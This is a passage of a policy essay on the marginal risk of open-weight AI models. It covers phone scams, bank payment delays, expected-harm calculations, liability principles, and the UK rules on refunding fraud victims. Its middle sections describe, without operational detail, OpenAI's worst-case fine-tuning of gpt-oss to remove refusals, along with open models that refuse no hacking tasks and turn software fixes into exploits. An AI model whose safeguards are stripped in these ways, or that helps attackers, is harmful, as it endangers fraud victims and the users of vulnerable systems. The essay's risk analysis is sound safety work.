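A payment delay acts later, after the victim has believed the story. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, which gives the bank time to investigate and the victim time to ring the bank's real number or talk to a relative. The caller has to keep the retired man frightened and in a hurry, so even a day's delay might end the scam.

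Delaying a payment is likely to help less when the scam victim is hopeful rather than frightened. OpenAI divides scams into a first contact, an attempt to create enthusiasm or panic, and the theft itself. Panic may fade by the next morning, but someone who has spent months writing to an invented partner, or watching imaginary profits grow, may assure the bank that the payment is genuine. The bank must then either overrule the customer or let the payment through.

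Partial defences deter misuse less when models are cheap to run. In the romance-scam experiment, a successful run with an open model cost about $0.20, while the median reported loss to a real romance scam was about $2,050. If the model were a gang's only expense, one payment of that size in every 10,000 attempts would cover the cost. A bank that stopped half of all such payments would raise this to two in 10,000, which is too small a change to put the gang out of business, though it would still save half of the victims' money. Defences that force the gang to keep buying new phone numbers and bank accounts may deter it more, because better models do not make those any cheaper.

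Payment delays also work only if a bank can see the payment. The fake wallet programs in Rapid7's case prompted victims for their recovery phrase, a list of words that gives anyone who has it full control of a cryptocurrency wallet. The gang could then use the phrase to empty the wallet directly, leaving no bank transfer to delay.

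## How the answer changes with the kind of harm

How much a model matters depends on the harm and on what people could do before the model came out. Gangs can already run scams with any of several open-weight models, so releasing one more may hardly change the amount of fraud. The same release could matter far more to someone who wants to break into a company's network or grow a dangerous virus but lacks the skill.

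Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It draws on threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. For scam calls, the steps look roughly like this:

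1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Here, a small gang phones retired people, poses as their bank and has a downloaded model do the talking.
2. Establish how much of the harm would exist without open-weight models. Fraudsters ran scam calls long before language models, and some now use closed ones.
3. List the existing defences, such as call authentication and payment delays, and find out how well they work.
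4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt. Banks might hold more payments, and models can help people recognise a scam.
6. State the assumptions, for instance that gangs can keep buying telephone numbers and that models will keep getting cheaper to run.

For scam calls, there is little good evidence of added harm. The marketplace and romance experiments had no real victims and no bank that could stop the payment, so they cannot show how much more money gangs would take.

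The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. Judging by the romance experiment, an open model saves a gang most of the cost of human workers. Its advantage over a closed model is smaller, since GPT and Sonnet also collected plenty of delivery fees in Squire's test, but the gang no longer risks losing its account. A new open model adds almost nothing to the ones the gang already has unless it is clearly more persuasive or cheaper.

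NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from weights already in circulation. By this definition, another open model that can run scam calls probably has a marginal risk close to zero, even if open models as a group have made fraud much cheaper.

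Kapoor and colleagues used their six steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step. A study of personalised phishing emails did not consider whether the emails would get past existing filters, which can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. A study of voice-cloning scams described the threat clearly but barely compared open models with closed ones. A study with gaps like these may still be correct, but it does not show whether open models add to the risk.

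### Many small losses or one enormous one

A simple formula helps to show why the model matters more for some harms:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The table applies it to scam calls and to attempts to cause an epidemic. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 million |
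| 50% more scam calls | 1,500,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1.5 million |
| 50% more scam calls, better defences | 1,500,000 | 0.05% | $1,000 | $0.75 million |
| Pathogen attempts | 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Pathogen attempts with a more capable model | 10 | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $5 billion |

In the scam example, a cheap model lets the gang make 50% more calls. If banks and telephone companies then halve the success rate, the expected loss falls below its original level, even though the gang still uses the model to make the extra calls. In the pathogen example, the number of attempts stays at ten, but the more capable model helps slightly more of them succeed, which adds $4 billion to the expected loss.

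Multiplying the success rate by five would multiply the expected loss by five in either case. Capability matters more for pathogens because a model could plausibly raise the success rate by a larger factor than it could for scams. Human fraudsters already know how to frighten people, and a model that persuaded five times as many victims would be remarkable. An amateur's chance of producing a pathogen starts so close to zero that competent advice might multiply it several times. With these numbers, one extra percentage point of success also costs far more for pathogens, at $100 billion across ten attempts compared with $10 million across a million scam calls.

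Defenders can also learn from scams as they happen. A million calls with a 0.1% success rate produce about 1,000 victims, and if the number rose to 1,500, banks would notice and could respond. Ten pathogen attempts with a 0.01% success rate have a 99.9% chance of all failing, and at 0.05% the chance is still 99.5%. Years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence of which rate was correct. For harms of this kind, somebody has to test what the model can do before its release, because the first loss to appear in the statistics could be the catastrophe.

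The pathogen figures are far less certain than the scam figures. The expected loss would be $100 million if the true success rate were a tenth as high and $10 billion if it were ten times as high, and nobody has the data to choose between these estimates.

### The four factors

The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, uses four factors to decide whether a release is too dangerous:

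- The deployment environment is where people run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including criminals and careless users.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible, especially anything the attacker could not otherwise manage.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

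A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same weights could therefore be acceptable in a country where banks stop most fraudulent payments and unacceptable in one where they do not. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula, but their factors roughly match the terms in the calculation above. More threat sources mean more attempts, greater capability raises the success rate, and resilience lowers both the success rate and the loss. The scam operation and the nurse line differ in deployment environment and threat source.

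For a closed model, Tse and colleagues would assess the product as the developer runs it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring. For an open model, they would assess the most it could do after fine-tuning by someone with expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's. They would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can monitor them all.

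This rule makes most sense when the attacker needs extra skill. It matters little for scam calls, which several unmodified models can already run. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that testers should specify the attacker in advance by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A scam centre may have plenty of staff, money and telephone lines but no scientists, while a lone graduate student in virology may have only the knowledge. A test designed around one could be misleading about the other.

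The framework also recommends lighter checks for models that are much less capable than the best closed ones. That is sensible for biological weapons if the best closed models are safe, but it does little to prevent fraud, because even a medium-sized model such as Qwen 3.8 27B can run a scam.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had already tried something similar before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an adversary who could not train such a model from scratch but had strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing.

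The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general ability stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols that another model had altered to contain errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

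The biology training worked fairly well. The altered model beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one set of written questions about biological threats, but did worse than experts at correcting protocols. It scored slightly higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It generally did better than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. But on most tests, at least one of those models scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.

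The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and without hints it completed none of the exercises in simulated networks. It often mismanaged its time or abandoned a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance what was already possible. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

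The test also gives some evidence about whether the risk depends on the model or the application. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals, which changed the weights, and from the browser, which is part of the application. In cybersecurity, the browser hardly helped, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps added at most four percentage points, so there the application could not make up for what the model lacked. Better software might have done more, since Wallace and colleagues cite research in which dividing an attack among several agents improved the results.

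Wallace and colleagues did not give other open models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have understated what a determined adversary could achieve with more data and better tools. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. The tests covered only biology and cybersecurity, so the favourable result doesn't show whether gpt-oss would help with fraud.

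### Fraud, intimate images, cyberattacks and biological weapons

On the evidence available in December 2026, open weights seem to matter in different ways for the four harms:

| Harm | What attackers mainly lack | What open weights add | Promising places to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Cheap labour | Cheaper attempts, but little from any single new model | Banks, telephone companies, police |
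| Non-consensual intimate images | Very little | Easy images of particular people, made on ordinary devices | Sites that share the images or specially tuned models |
| Cyberattacks | Skill and time | Considerable skill at low cost, with no account to close | Release decisions, faster repairs |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory skill, materials and perhaps knowledge | Uncertain, but potentially very serious | Training data, release decisions, control of materials |

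For intimate images, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable as early as 2024. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made producing them much easier. Once someone fine-tunes a model to depict a particular person, others can use it without expertise, and many of these models run on a laptop or phone. The developer of a closed image model can block these requests, but users of an open one can remove the block.

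Releasing those models contributed greatly to the harm, but their developers can now do very little about it. A new image model with excellent safeguards would not help the victims, because people would keep using the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more realistic to crack down on models tuned for this purpose and on the spread of the images.

The evidence about cyberattacks has changed most. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model. But they said their rating assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

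Those assumptions look weaker now. In July 2026, Kimi K3 still scored less than half the average of the top American models on hacking, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In November, Moonshot AI published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the new model matched a closed Anthropic model from June at attacking three simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

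Fixing software can also help attackers, because developers of open-source programs often publish a fix before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These results come from tests rather than real crimes, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the Anthropic model completed AISI's hardest network. But they are good evidence that an open-weight release can now give attackers skills that few of them had before.

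The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. NTIA added that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Both points were made about much weaker models than those of late 2026, although an attacker with better advice would still need a laboratory.

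More recent evidence is less reassuring. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, though this is not a finding that the model could do so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks, and refused none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's doubt may therefore soon apply to models that anyone can download, if it does not already.

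### When the baseline moves

A release that would have added substantial risk in 2024 may add almost none in 2026, because other models have caught up. Critics of marginal risk object that this lets each developer justify a dangerous release by pointing to the previous one.

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

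The estimated gap between open-weight and closed models is a little longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it only matched one nearly seven months old. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap for GLM-5.3.

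A single figure can also hide large differences between skills. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into working attacks.

The danger can grow even if the gap between open-weight and closed models stays the same. AISI concluded in December that the gap in hacking ability had broadly held since July, while open-weight models had become better at hacking. Anyone who assessed only the gap would have missed that improvement, which is the change that matters to a hospital with old software.

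Comparing an open model with a closed one is also misleading if the comparison ignores who can use the closed model. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models and monitors their use. An open model with the same skill would greatly increase what criminals can do, even though AI could already do the same things. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions, to represent what an attacker might obtain by jailbreaking the closed model. The comparison is reasonable if jailbreaks are easy, but it makes an open release look safer than it is if they are difficult.

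Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* draws the opposite lesson, that arguing over access to a closed model has little point when open ones are catching up. This overlooks the value of a delay. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good. A few months is enough to repair a great deal of software, but probably too short to introduce checks on synthetic DNA orders in many countries.

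Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive open models raises the success rate of pathogen attempts by 15% compared with the one before. Together the increases would quadruple the rate, from 0.01% to 0.04%, even though a developer might dismiss each one as too small to measure reliably. The expected loss in the earlier example would rise from $1 billion to $4 billion. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

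The case for a moving baseline is still partly right. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another copy protects nobody and deprives nurse lines and researchers of a useful tool. But this holds only if the earlier model is equally useful to an attacker in practice. A new model that needs a tenth of the hardware could add considerable risk even if it scores no higher. The argument also works only for one release at a time. As NTIA puts it, the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an equally unsafe open model.

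The alternative is a fixed standard. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, regardless of what others have released. That evidence is hard to obtain. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A standard requiring proof of safety would therefore block almost every capable open model, including many that would do far more good than harm.

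It seems best to use different standards for different harms. For fraud, marginal risk is a reasonable standard for judging an individual release, because the losses are visible and banks can respond as they grow. For biological weapons, a fixed limit on capability makes more sense, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and may come without warning. Cyberattacks are somewhere in between, because defenders can repair most of the damage from an ordinary break-in, but an attack on a power grid or a hospital could kill people before anyone had time to adapt.

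A fixed limit would still require someone to decide before release how much evidence is enough. NTIA points out that most research examines models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may arrive only after the weights have spread. A developer can reduce this problem by testing a deliberately altered copy before release, as OpenAI did. But if it then holds back a dangerous model and a competitor publishes a similar one, attackers still get the capability, so a limit that only some developers observe may delay them by no more than a few months.

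## Principles for dividing responsibility

A developer can test a model carefully, release it in good faith and still learn that criminals are using it. Suppose the retired man has sent £8,000 to the scam operation, and the nurse line, which uses the same model, has told a man having a heart attack to see his doctor next week. People who argue about who is responsible for such harms usually appeal to intent, causal contribution, foreseeability, control, benefit or least-cost avoidance, and these principles often point to different parties.

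### Intent and causal contribution

If responsibility depends on intent, a party is responsible for the harm it meant to cause. The scam operation is then responsible for the £8,000, and neither the developer nor the host is. Nobody is responsible for the heart attack, which is the main objection to relying on intent alone. If the health organisation had dropped an emergency rule to save money, it would have meant no harm, but the caller would still have a good claim against it. Knowing about a harm can also come close to intending it. If a host keeps running the model for the gang after the police have explained what the account is for, it can hardly defend itself by saying it only wanted the fee.

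Causal contribution is about whose acts made a difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, British and American courts usually start with the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The heart-attack patient would have gone to hospital if the model had given better advice, or if the deployer had added a working emergency rule, so the developer and the deployer both contributed. If the model ran on a host's computers, the host contributed too.

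The test works badly for the scam. If the gang could have used any of five models, the man would have lost his money even if the developer of the chosen model had kept its weights private. But when one sufficient cause acts before another can, courts hold only the first party liable. By analogy, the developer whose model was used for the call would count as a cause, but not the developers of the four unused models. However, courts also tend to clear a defendant whose act did not make the harm more likely. This reasoning is close to the idea of marginal risk, and it would help a developer that released the fifth model capable of the same scam.

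Courts treat failing to protect someone differently from disabling a protection. A bystander who doesn't rescue a swimmer is usually not liable, but someone who stops a lifeguard from doing so often is. A person who removes a model's refusals and publishes the copy therefore seems more likely to be liable than a developer who never trained any refusals, although criminals get much the same model from both. The developer might still be liable under an exception for people who created the danger they failed to protect others from.

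Causal contribution can be used to rule parties out, but it includes too many parties to determine which of the rest are responsible. The telephone company and the maker of the gang's graphics card also contributed to the scam.

### Foreseeability and control

Under the principle of foreseeability, a party is responsible for the kinds of harm it could reasonably have expected, even if it could not have predicted the particular victim. By late 2026, any developer of a capable chat model can expect some people to use it for fraud and some health organisations to build on it. A website that hosts a model can expect harmful use if the model's page advertises that it never refuses, and the nurse line can certainly expect calls about chest pain.

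But almost every misuse of a general-purpose tool is foreseeable in this sense. Telephone companies know that fraudsters use their lines, and nobody thinks this alone obliges them to reimburse every victim. Responsibility also depends on how likely and how serious the harm was, and whether the party could reasonably have done anything about it.

Under the principle of control, a party is responsible for what it had the power to prevent. The health organisation controls the nurse line's questions, emergency rules and staff, and the gang controls everything about its own calls. The model's developer controls neither operation. A host that runs the model has far more control than a website that only stores the weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) concludes that managing sophisticated users' misuse of open models means concentrating on the downstream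 effects of that misuse.

It is fairer to judge a developer's responsibility by the control it had when it decided to publish a model's weights, which was complete, than by its control at the time of the harm. The developer can reasonably object to being held responsible for conduct it cannot supervise, but it gave up the ability to supervise by choosing to publish. If only control at the time of the harm counted, a company could escape responsibility by giving its model away, while a competitor that kept its weights private and watched for misuse would remain responsible.

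### Benefit and least-cost avoidance

Another principle is that those who profit from an activity should bear some of the harm it does. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's moral case for charging developers, though no legal tool enforces it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they also suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of the model partly because accountability would then be simple. A company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed.

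Similarly, British banks' trade association objects that technology firms "profit" from fraud that starts on their platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026).

However, profit is often a poor guide to harm. Some of the open models in Squire's marketplace experiment were so cheap to run that a host would have earned almost nothing from the scam. A developer that gives away its weights may earn nothing from either telephone service. The nurse line's callers benefit most from it, but they should not have to pay for its mistakes. A levy on developers' profits could finance a compensation fund, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same profits.

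Least-cost avoidance places the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whether or not that party did anything wrong. In an invented example, scams cost the people of one town £1 million a year. Banks could prevent £500,000 of this loss by holding suspicious payments, at a cost of £100,000, including the inconvenience to honest customers. A model's developer could prevent £50,000 by strengthening the model's refusals, at a cost of £200,000. The banks would spend 20p for each pound of loss prevented and the developer would spend £4, so the banks should act and the developer's measure isn't worth its cost.

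The deployer of a nurse line can probably add a recorded warning about chest pain for less than it would cost the developer to make the model reliable in every medical setting. But if a hundred nurse lines share the same flaw, one correction by the developer could cost less than a hundred separate safeguards. A host that serves many of these lines could also apply a single filter to all of them.

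This principle can hold an innocent party responsible for someone else's crime. Banks, for example, did not invent the story about the retired man's account. The principle is therefore more convincing as a way to assign the work of prevention than to assign blame.

### When a criminal makes the final choice

A developer's most natural defence is that a free adult chose to commit the fraud. Common-law courts accept a version of this defence, called "superseding cause". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a second person's act can break the causal chain between the first person's act and the harm. The second person must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, without coercion and without a motive supplied by the first. They must also be seriously at fault, usually because they intended the harm.

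The scam operation meets all these conditions, so the doctrine would tend to clear the developer. The health organisation does not meet them, because carelessly leaving out an emergency rule would not normally break the chain of causation, and a developer whose model gave dangerous advice could still be liable. The doctrine therefore protects developers better against claims arising from crime than against claims arising from honest mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who wants liability to make developers more careful about misuse.

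The doctrine has a moral basis, because the gang's members chose to commit the fraud and blaming only the developer would ignore that choice. Their choice makes them responsible, but it does not show that the developer is not. Suppose a house-sitter promises to lock the front door but forgets, and a burglar walks in. The burglar acted freely, but the lock was meant to keep out people who freely decide to steal. A criminal's choice cannot excuse someone for omitting a precaution they had a duty to take against criminals. The disagreement about developers is therefore about which precautions against criminals they owe to other people.

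A scammer can be fully responsible for a fraud while others are also responsible, because responsibility is not a fixed sum. Suppose a developer skips its tests and fails to notice that its model generates false but reassuring details when a customer hesitates. A gang uses the model to take £8,000 from the retired man. Elsewhere, an honest shop uses it as a sales assistant, and a customer loses £8,000 by relying on a false guarantee from the model. The developer was equally careless in both cases, because the gang's guilt does not change what the developer did or should have known.

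The developer may still be less responsible for the fraud than for the false guarantee, for instance because the gang would have succeeded with another model. The developer would then be less responsible because its carelessness was only weakly connected to the man's loss. The same would be true if the other cause were an accident, so the developer's share of the blame is not smaller because the gang is also to blame.

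Compensation is more like a fixed sum, since the man lost £8,000 and should not get back more than that. But when several wrongdoers jointly cause a harm, each is commonly liable for all of it, so the victim can collect the full amount from whichever of them can pay.

### Knives, chemicals and known criminals

How much a supplier owes to possible victims depends heavily on what it sells and what it knows about the buyer.

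| What the supplier does | What it knows | What people can reasonably expect of it | Nearest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells kitchen knives | A few unknown buyers will misuse them | A sound product, with no questions about its use | Releasing a model that adds little to what criminals already have |
| Sells a chemical that can go into explosives | A very few buyers could do enormous damage | Limits on sales, checks on buyers, reports of suspicious orders | Releasing a model with unusual skill in hacking or biology |
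| Supplies someone it knows to be planning a crime | This buyer intends harm | Refusal | Running a model for an account the host knows to be a scam |

The nurse line is an ordinary customer in the first two cases, and may find the checks on chemicals a nuisance. Those checks are worth the trouble because the chemicals could do so much harm and most people don't need them. Neither is true of fluent conversation, so a developer whose model is merely good at talking is more like the knife seller.

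A chemical supplier can decide on each order separately, but a developer that publishes a model's weights makes one decision for everybody. To screen users in a similar way, the developer has to give access only to selected users at first, or not publish the weights at all.

The third case is the clearest morally, and the law can punish it severely. In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) quotes an 1861 English statute under which anyone who aids a serious crime is liable to the same punishment as the main offender. Kaiserman thinks the law should abandon accomplice liability. Without it, the host could still be liable, because a legislature could make it a separate offence to supply someone known to be planning a fraud.

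General awareness that some customers are criminals is not knowledge of this kind. An open-weight developer will seldom know who the gang is, but a host may find out from a police warning or its own monitoring. Once it does, the host moves from the first row of the table to the last, even though the model has not changed.

### When the deployer cannot be found or cannot pay

Economists who study accidents care less about who made the final choice than about whether making a party pay would prevent enough harm to justify the cost. If the police could catch every scammer and make them repay everything, there would be much less reason to make anyone else pay.

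In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish a "disappearing defendant", who never comes to court, from a "judgment-proof" one, who does but cannot pay the full damages. The scam operation may be both. If one scammer in 100 comes to court and can pay only $30,000, the expected damages for stealing $100,000 are $300.

Honest deployers can be judgment-proof too. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. The effect on safety depends on whether the legal rule is strict liability, under which a party pays for any harm it causes, or negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take proper care.

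Suppose a nurse line has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 harm, and a $2,000 safeguard would cut that chance to 5%. (The probabilities and the safeguard's cost are invented.) The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $5,000, which is more than it costs, so proper care requires it.

| Nurse line's assets and legal rule | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with it | Does it pay to add it? |
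|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to pay in full, strict liability | $10,000 | $2,000 + $5,000 = $7,000 | Yes |
| $30,000, strict liability | $3,000 | $2,000 + $1,500 = $3,500 | No |
| $30,000, negligence | $3,000 | $2,000 | Yes |
| $15,000, negligence | $1,500 | $2,000 | No |

A negligence rule gives the poorer nurse line a stronger incentive to be careful, because the nurse line avoids liability if it takes proper care. Shavell finds that this makes the problem less severe, but a party with few enough assets will still neglect safety.

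One remedy is to require deployers to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out people with few assets. Here, that might include a small charity with a useful service. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the deployer is. An insurer could easily confirm that a nurse line has an emergency rule, but it would be harder to tell how attentively the nurses read the transcripts.

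Neither requirement would have much effect on a gang in hiding, which will not buy insurance. Lawmakers therefore look to others in the chain who have a known address and enough money. The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), an advocacy group, considers it unsound to change liability law to benefit victims just because the wrongdoer has no money or is beyond the courts' reach. This is right about blame, since a gang's lack of money does not make anyone else guilty. But a duty to pay can also encourage prevention. It then makes sense to impose it on a party that can do something about the harm, but wealth alone is not a good enough reason.

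### Making banks refund fraud victims

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse individuals, small businesses and charities that a fraudster has tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They may deduct up to £100, and can reject a claim if the customer was not careful enough. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used AI, so nobody has to identify the model to settle a claim.

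Receiving firms provide the accounts that fraudsters need to collect the money, and having to pay half gave these firms more reason to look for those accounts.

In the rule's first 18 months, victims recovered 88% of qualifying losses, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). The proportion is lower when scams outside the scheme are included. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that firms reimbursed 65% of losses after the rule, up from 54% before it.

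A refund only moves the loss from the victim to the bank, so the rule's effect on fraud matters more. Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams on the main instant-transfer system was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

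Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Scams that sent money abroad, which the rule does not cover, grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that growth, and if scams that victims are slow to report fell as much as the others, the rule's net effect would be between a cost of £4 million and a benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud might well have grown without it.

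The rule affected every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms that had the most of it before, as one would expect if the rule worked, but firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

However, Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from authorised payments, in which the victim makes the transfer, rose 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. These figures include international payments and larger companies, and count cases when firms close them, so they do not contradict the earlier fall, but they make it doubtful that the improvement has lasted.

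Guaranteed refunds might also make customers careless. The PSR has seen no sign of this, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But this is weak evidence, because only 24% of surveyed consumers knew about the policy, and those who didn't know about it are unlikely to have taken more risks because of it.

Banks complain that other companies could do more to prevent scams. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and 16% on telephone networks, and each of the two channels accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, wants marketplaces to verify sellers and use secure payment systems, which would probably have made Squire's furniture scam much harder. Banks want to share the cost, but their argument has some merit, because if they pay for everything, a platform that could cheaply block a fraudulent advertisement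 has less reason to do so. The regulator agrees that technology and telephone companies should play a part, and the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) included plans for a formal consultation in December on the reimbursement policy.

### Duties before release

A bank can examine a payment before it leaves the account, but an open-weight developer never sees the scam call. If the developer had to refund every victim, it could do little to prevent the next fraud except stop releasing models. Ng's warning about motor makers shutting down applies to this kind of liability.

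A developer's lack of control over later use does not excuse it from duties that end at release, because these don't require it to supervise anyone. It can test the model, including a copy with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can document the weaknesses that deployers need to know about, such as a tendency to give confident but wrong doses. It can also choose whether to publish the weights, give selected users access first, or keep the weights private.

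A developer that fails to test its model and report the results could reasonably be held responsible for harm that doing so would have prevented. If a simple test would have revealed the wrong doses, and the nurse line would have added a check after reading about them, the developer shares responsibility for an overdose. The retired man who lost £8,000 to a scam has a much weaker claim against the developer. Testing might have shown that the model could run a scam, but the gang could have used other models, so the developer can deserve criticism for skipping the test without owing him the money.

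Precautions against the largest harms have to come before a model is released, because the threat of paying damages afterwards is not enough, even for a developer that is easy to find. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. A small laboratory whose model could help someone start an epidemic is in the same position, and no AI company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

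The developer should not be the only one to check those precautions. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property*, a company that searches hard for ways to misuse its model may find some that it cannot prevent. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers, so it has a reason not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside testers to lead the search, but warn that those testers can have interests of their own, for instance because of who funds them.

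## What the law asks of developers and deployers

As of December 2026, most of the law that applies to the two telephone services concerns what people do with a model. Fraud law covers the scam, while the nurse line must follow rules on medical devices, privacy and professional care. Rules for the companies that train models are newer, and the American ones mainly concern catastrophes.

### The scam call

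A phone-fraud gang commits a crime whether a person or a model speaks to the victim. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, anyone who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money or cause a loss faces up to ten years in prison, even if the victim pays nothing. The American wire-fraud statute covers schemes to defraud people by telephone or internet across state or national borders, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, or 30 if the scheme affects a bank.

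The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing that statute and others against people who use AI to break into computers. The priority does not extend to other crimes committed with AI, such as a scam that persuades a retired man to send the money himself.

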